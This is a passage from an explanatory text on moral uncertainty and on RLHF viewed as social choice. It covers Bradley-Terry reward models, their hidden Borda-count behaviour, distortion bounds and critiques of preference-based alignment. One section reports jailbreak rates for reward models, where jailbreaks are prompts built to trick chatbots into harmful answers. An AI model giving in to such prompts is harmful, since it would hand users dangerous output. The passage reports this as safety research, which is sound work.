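The objection is stronger when it concerns how people live by their views. A pacifist may admit a 30% chance that some wars are justified and still refuse to fight, just as someone can doubt that a promise was wise and keep it anyway. But by the weighted average, the pacifist should enlist if the stakes in favor of fighting are high enough, and change sides again when the estimates change. The pacifist could reasonably answer that refusing to fight was never a prediction about which theory is true.

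A defender can reply that commitment does not excuse recklessness. Susan takes a large risk with Charlotte's life if she gives the whole vial to Anne out of loyalty to a theory she only half believes. Critics also complain that a good person cares about patients and promises, and that caring about "rightness" as such is a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both, because discovering that an action is wrong should change what they care about. The method has more to offer people who are torn, as Susan is, than people who have made up their minds and are arguing with each other.

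Szabo and Modgil interpret the credences mainly as the shares of a population that support each theory. If 60 people are certain of utilitarianism and 40 are certain of the robot's rule, the credence in utilitarianism is 60%, even though no individual is 60% sure of it. The weighted average is then a kind of vote and has to be defended as one, which includes explaining why the 60 may overrule the 40 on something the 40 think is forbidden.

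Szabo and Modgil also concede that scores are a "thin" picture of moral theories, because they leave out why a theory favours an action. They add that numbers cannot properly represent theories built on duties. The robot's rule, for example, requires it to go to the patient but doesn't supply the score of 3. With the credences fixed, the robot goes to the patient if the score is above 1.5 and to the insulin if it is below. Rescaling to equal variance would make the score irrelevant, but with only two rooms the robot would then simply follow the theory with 60% of the credence and leave the patient.

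## Human judgements as training data for AI

The firefighting robot could not act until somebody gave it a score for each room. Companies that build chatbots need far more scores, because a chatbot can give countless answers to countless questions. They usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better and calculate scores from the choices. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It turns the question of what the system should value into the statistical problem of finding the scores that best predict people's choices.

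### From choices to scores

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure, which has four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, the rater, picks the better one. Raters do this for many prompts.
2. Engineers assume that every answer has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. They use the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).
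3. They train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They adjust it until its scores make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.
4. They train the chatbot to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model.

If A and B have the same score, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A scores 1 higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 3 higher, the chance is 95%. Engineers use raters' choices to estimate the scores. If 75% of raters prefer A, the best fit puts A's score ln 3, or about 1.1, above B's. To fit many scores at once, engineers minimise a total error. Each choice adds ln(1 + e^(rejected answer's score − chosen answer's score)) to this total, which is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

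The great advantage is that nobody has to define "helpful" or "rude". As Halpern and colleagues point out, people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it formally. The reward model can also score answers that no rater has seen, and engineers can measure how well it predicts rater choices they held back from training. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues report in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that by 2024 RLHF had become the main way OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their language models more capable and easier to control.

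The method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. That makes sense if they are checking whether a summary is accurate. If they disagree about values, the fit combines their views into one ranking, and the last step can exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, which gives a gap of 0.2 between the two scores, and the original model was equally likely to write either. In the idealised version of the last step, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(k × gap), where k is how hard the engineers push towards high scores. With k = 10, the chatbot writes A 88% of the time.

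### What the scores leave out

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. It doesn't affect the chatbot's training either, because the last step also compares answers to the same prompt. But because the comparisons only determine differences, nobody can tell from them whether the better answer is good enough to give. Suppose 88% of raters prefer A to B as advice about chest pain, and 88% prefer C to D as advice about cooking pasta. The score gap is 2 in both cases, but C and D may both be fine, while A may be dangerous advice that is a little less dangerous than B.

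The reward model still gives each answer a score, and a 3 for an answer about chest pain looks comparable with a 3 for an answer about pasta, even though no comparison in the data links the two. Engineers can partly fix this by including a standard answer, such as "please see a doctor", among the options for each prompt. The scores then show which answers are better than the standard one. Choosing the standard answer sets the zero-point, and people can disagree about where that should be.

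The gaps also measure how many raters agree, not how much they care. The gap is 2.9 if 95% of raters slightly prefer one joke to another, but zero if raters split evenly over whether a chatbot should help someone to end their life, however strongly both halves feel.

Raters may split evenly between two answers for at least three reasons. They may think the answers equally good and pick at random, half may strongly prefer each answer, or each rater may be unable to rank the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines the last case. The usual form has no option for "I can't rank these", so raters facing incomparable answers may choose one today and the other tomorrow. The paper proves that these choices appear irrational under the assumption that people can rank every pair of answers, even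 though the rater has made no mistake.

The small-improvement argument about careers illustrates how the formula handles these choices. Suppose raters cannot rank A and B, so they split 50–50, but 95% prefer A+, a slightly improved A, to A. The improvement doesn't settle the comparison with B, so raters also split 50–50 between A+ and B. If engineers collect equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

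| Comparison | Raters' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The fit places B between A and A+, although the raters' choices did not show that order. It also underestimates how clearly A+ improves on A. Adding a "tie" button would not be enough to prevent this, because the usual method counts a tie as half a win for each answer, which gives the same 50%. Asking the same rater about A, A+ and B would be more informative, since someone who really thought A and B equally good would choose A+ over B.

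### The hidden Borda count

Fitting a single ranking to many people's choices is an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone intended it as one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fit ranks answers as the Borda count does, given enough data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and freedom to give each answer any score. The key equation behind this result goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, but the 2023 paper showed what it implied for training AI on the judgements of people who disagree.

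Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the fitted scores are about 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

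The individual predictions are poor, but the totals are right. Across its two comparisons, A wins 55% of the time both in the data and according to the scores, and B wins 72.5%. This is how the proof works:

1. At the best fit, no small change in an answer's score reduces the total error.
2. For the Bradley-Terry formula, this happens only when the wins that the scores predict for an answer equal the wins it actually got.
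3. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Ranking by total wins is called the Borda count. B wins here because nobody ranks it last, while 45% think A is the worst of the three. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over strong but narrower support. Whether that is good depends on how strongly the raters prefer one option to another, which they were never asked to report. B is the better choice for the group if the 55% who prefer A like B almost as much, but A is better if B is nearly useless to them and the other 45% barely mind A.

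The result also depends on C, which every rater thinks is worse than B. Without C, A wins by 55% to 45%. C might be a clumsy paraphrase of B, in which case B comes first because it also beats a worse version of itself. Language models produce many near-copies, so this could matter more in training chatbots than in elections. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone first has to decide what counts as close. The remedy's guarantee also assumes that preferences change only gradually between similar answers, so it does not cover a paraphrase that everybody likes noticeably less.

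Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 55% falsely ranked B below C, then A would win 55% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 45%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. A few paid raters labelling summaries probably have little reason to do so, but an organised group with strong views about a political question might.

Another routine step changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems first reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a single majority label, treating the minority's choices as noise. Fitting scores to those labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In this example, A then comes first, so an engineer who sees the step as cleaning the data has in effect chosen to give the 55% their favourite.

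Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a case in which the minority has much more at stake. A chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. When users compare responses, most prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants and the other 20% each gain 10, including the information raises average utility by 1.2. But users reject it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

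This doesn't always happen. They prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. The grants break this condition because opinions vary far more about them than about, say, essay deadlines. They also prove that no method of this kind can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has.

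### When everyone agrees and the score does not

If every rater prefers one answer to another, a Borda count ranks it higher. A real reward model may not, because it calculates scores from features of the answers and so cannot set each score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They proved that when it is fitted with the Bradley-Terry error, or many similar ones, it can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. It can also contradict a consistent majority ranking, even when every pair is compared equally often.

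The paper's construction is easier to follow with labels such as "detail" and "politeness". Suppose 60% of raters value detail and politeness equally, while 40% want as little detail as possible and don't care about politeness. Raters compare a long, a medium and a short answer. A fourth answer is a version of the short one with a tiny bit less detail and slightly more politeness.

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
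|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, edited | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0003 |

The raters split 60–40 on every pair of the original three answers, so the best fit spaces their scores evenly. Detail alone produces this spacing, so politeness gets a weight of zero. Adding a nearly identical copy of each answer hardly changes the fit. Everyone prefers the edited short answer to the original, because one group likes the politeness and the other likes the brevity. The reward model gives the edited answer a lower score because the score depends only on detail, which the edit reduced.

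The difference in this example is tiny, and engineers often train the features as well as the weights, so the proof doesn't show how often real reward models make such mistakes. But *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that the failure persists in more flexible models, including polynomial scores of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They explain that comparisons in common directions, or between very different answers, have more influence on the fit, so a small improvement that everyone wants can be outweighed.

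Choosing the comparisons differently may fix the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under further assumptions, weighted sums respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all involve equally large differences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but fits it with a different method, which produced fewer violations than Bradley-Terry on artificial and real data. Ge and colleagues had already designed a rule that satisfies both of their conditions, though it is a voting procedure rather than the error minimisation engineers normally use.

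### How much benefit a method can lose

Unanimity is a minimal test, and a more demanding one is how well off users are on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a system could provide to the average utility it does provide. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means users may get only a fifth of the benefit they could have had.

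They give each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that everyone chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utilities multiplied by a number β. At β = 1, someone who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better one 73% of the time. At β = 10, that person almost never errs. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

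(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The Borda count has a distortion of at most the square of this, and therefore so does RLHF with no limit on how far the chatbot may drift from the original model.

| β | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

More reliable raters make the worst case worse because errors carry information. When people err often on close calls and rarely on important ones, the pattern of errors shows how much they care about each choice, which can't be learned from error-free judgements that only show how they rank the options.

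The proof of the lower limit uses a population like the following. With β = 10, suppose 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 95.2% get nothing from A and 0.01 from every other answer. The minority nearly always choose A, while the majority choose against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. Yet A's average utility is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of each other answer. With many answers to choose from, no method can find A from these comparisons except by luck.

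A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains the chatbot, without using scores, to produce a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in pairwise comparisons. With the council's majority cycle, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time. In the 55–45 example, it would always give A, which 45% of raters like least, so a better guarantee does not always mean a better result.

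The gap between Nash learning and RLHF widens when the chatbot has to stay close to the original model, as it does in practice. Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best system that also stays close. The worst case for RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and has no limit if engineers pair answers in certain ways. When people disagree, no set of scores fits every comparison, and the fit is less accurate on pairs that raters seldom see. If the original model almost never writes the most frequently compared answer, the chatbot has to choose between answers with unreliable scores. Gölz and colleagues add that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena use the same fit to rank AI models, so the top model may be much less useful to the average user than another on the list.

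These are worst cases, and a real population may be nothing like the one in the proof. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, provide some evidence from people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. Nash learning had a modest average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. Their own method, which can give different groups different answers, reduced this to 1.08, a useful improvement. But giving each group the answer it prefers works better for coffee than for questions on which people object to what the chatbot tells others.

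### One score, several scores or a range

Engineers can keep more of the disagreement by using a reward model that returns a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on data from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without specifying which criterion applied to each pair. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

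| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its distribution cut the jailbreak rate to about half that of the ordinary combined model, but it also lowered accuracy by two points. A second version of the method reduced the jailbreak rate to 20.3%. The share of variation attributed to missing information was also higher when the data mixed the two standards, so engineers could use it to detect that raters had been answering different questions. The researchers tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour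 could differ.

Caution of this kind depends on where zero is set, which comparisons do not determine. The same choices can fit two different scales. If leaving out the grant information counts as 0 for everyone, the worst result of including it is −1, so the cautious rule leaves it out. If missing the information counts as a loss of 10 for the students who need it, the worst result of leaving it out is −10, so the rule includes it.

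Others want to keep several scores and give some priority over the rest. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a weighted sum allows enough helpfulness to make up for a severe safety violation. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an instruction to shut down strict priority over any task, however valuable. This means abandoning the continuity axiom. Abandoning it is easier to justify for a shutdown instruction than for harm in general, because a system can usually tell whether it has received such an instruction.

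The best defence of a single score is that the chatbot has to give some answer. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) criticises fixed reward models but makes this point forcefully against the alternatives. Keeping several scores only postpones the weighing. The system can list the answers that no other answer beats on every score, but it must then pick one by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time.

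A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, draws on Chang's philosophical work to defend using a single score. Helpfulness and harmlessness may have no common unit, but refusing to explain how to build a bomb is still clearly better than explaining it. The post recommends asking raters which answer is better for humanity and fitting one score to their judgements, instead of scoring the two values separately and adding them up. This works in the bomb example, but easy cases do not show that answers can be compared in hard ones, and raters may have little idea what is best for humanity.

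A system can pick an answer without claiming that it is the best, so Spizzirri's argument proves less than it seems to. Sen's rule requires only that no other answer is better. An arbitrary choice among such answers is a problem only if the system presents it as the result of careful judgement. Unlike a person choosing a career, a chatbot can also set out both answers, ask what the user cares about or, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest for controversial questions, vary its answer so that it does not always leave out the same considerations.

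Bao and colleagues tested whether current models do anything like this. They gave four models 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, missing information or disagreement between the people affected. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty as the researchers wanted, and 27.2% did so at least partly. They call the study a pilot, and they chose both the prompts and the standard. The results suggest that models often answer as if there were no conflict, but they don't show that training on single scores is the cause.

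### Whether preferences are the right target

Conitzer and colleagues accept that training involves combining people's judgements and want developers to do it openly, using results from social choice theory. Developers would have to say who gives feedback, what form it takes and which rule combines it. Besides choosing between two answers, people could approve or disapprove of answers, rank only some of them or give imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9". Conitzer and colleagues expect this approach to make systems fairer, better informed and easier for people to accept.

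The theory does not determine which voting rule to use, as one of their examples shows. Of 23 voters, 4 rank three options A, B, C, 4 rank them A, C, B, 9 rank them B, C, A, 4 rank them C, A, B and 2 rank them C, B, A. The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a third method, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest of these, A over B, and puts B first. If a company announced its rule in advance, the losers would still complain, but they would know which rule they were objecting to.

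*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that combining people's preferences, however openly, is the wrong goal for alignment. People construct preferences from reasons and values, change them with the context and may have no complete ranking to report. The paper proposes aligning each system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. For example, a pupil may prefer a tutor who gives the answers, but a good tutor doesn't always do so.

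This proposal works well for the tutor, because people broadly agree on what tutors are for. It is harder to apply to a general assistant that one person uses for tax advice and another for companionship. Agreed standards also need interpreting, and developers might well ask raters again, this time about which of two answers better fits the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would count this as progress, since they complain that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. But developers could still use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these judgements into scores, which would raise all the questions about voting rules again.

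Some developers already use written standards. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares two answers against written principles, and engineers use its probability of choosing each answer to train the reward model. Conitzer and colleagues note that the researchers who introduced the method said they chose the principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. These partly replace human raters, so Hollender and Kraiczy treat the principles as the voters. Failures of unanimity then look more serious, because one answer can easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, whereas thousands of people will rarely all agree on a pair of answers.

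*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in, and researchers were increasingly replacing human raters with artificial data and AI judges. Smart and colleagues worry that this could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values in a system. When human raters disagree, the disagreement is visible in the data until someone reduces their ratings to a majority vote, but if a single model makes all the comparisons, the data may contain no disagreement.

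Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that neither preferences nor plain written principles are adequate. They want "thick models of value" that record why people value something and how their values fit together. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another ranks it below, preference data record only the two rankings. A thicker model would also record that one group cares about finding the truth and the other about dignity and safety, which would give the groups something to discuss. Such a model is also meant to distinguish a lasting value, such as friendship, from a habit, such as compulsive scrolling, although both appear in people's choices.

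Somebody has to decide which choices express real values, and a company could use that power to overrule its users. Edelman and colleagues reply that anyone who seriously tries to learn from preferences already makes such decisions when choosing which comparisons to ask about or which choices to exclude as mistakes. This is a good reply to people who think preference data are neutral. Their approach is much less developed than the one they criticise, and they describe it as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.
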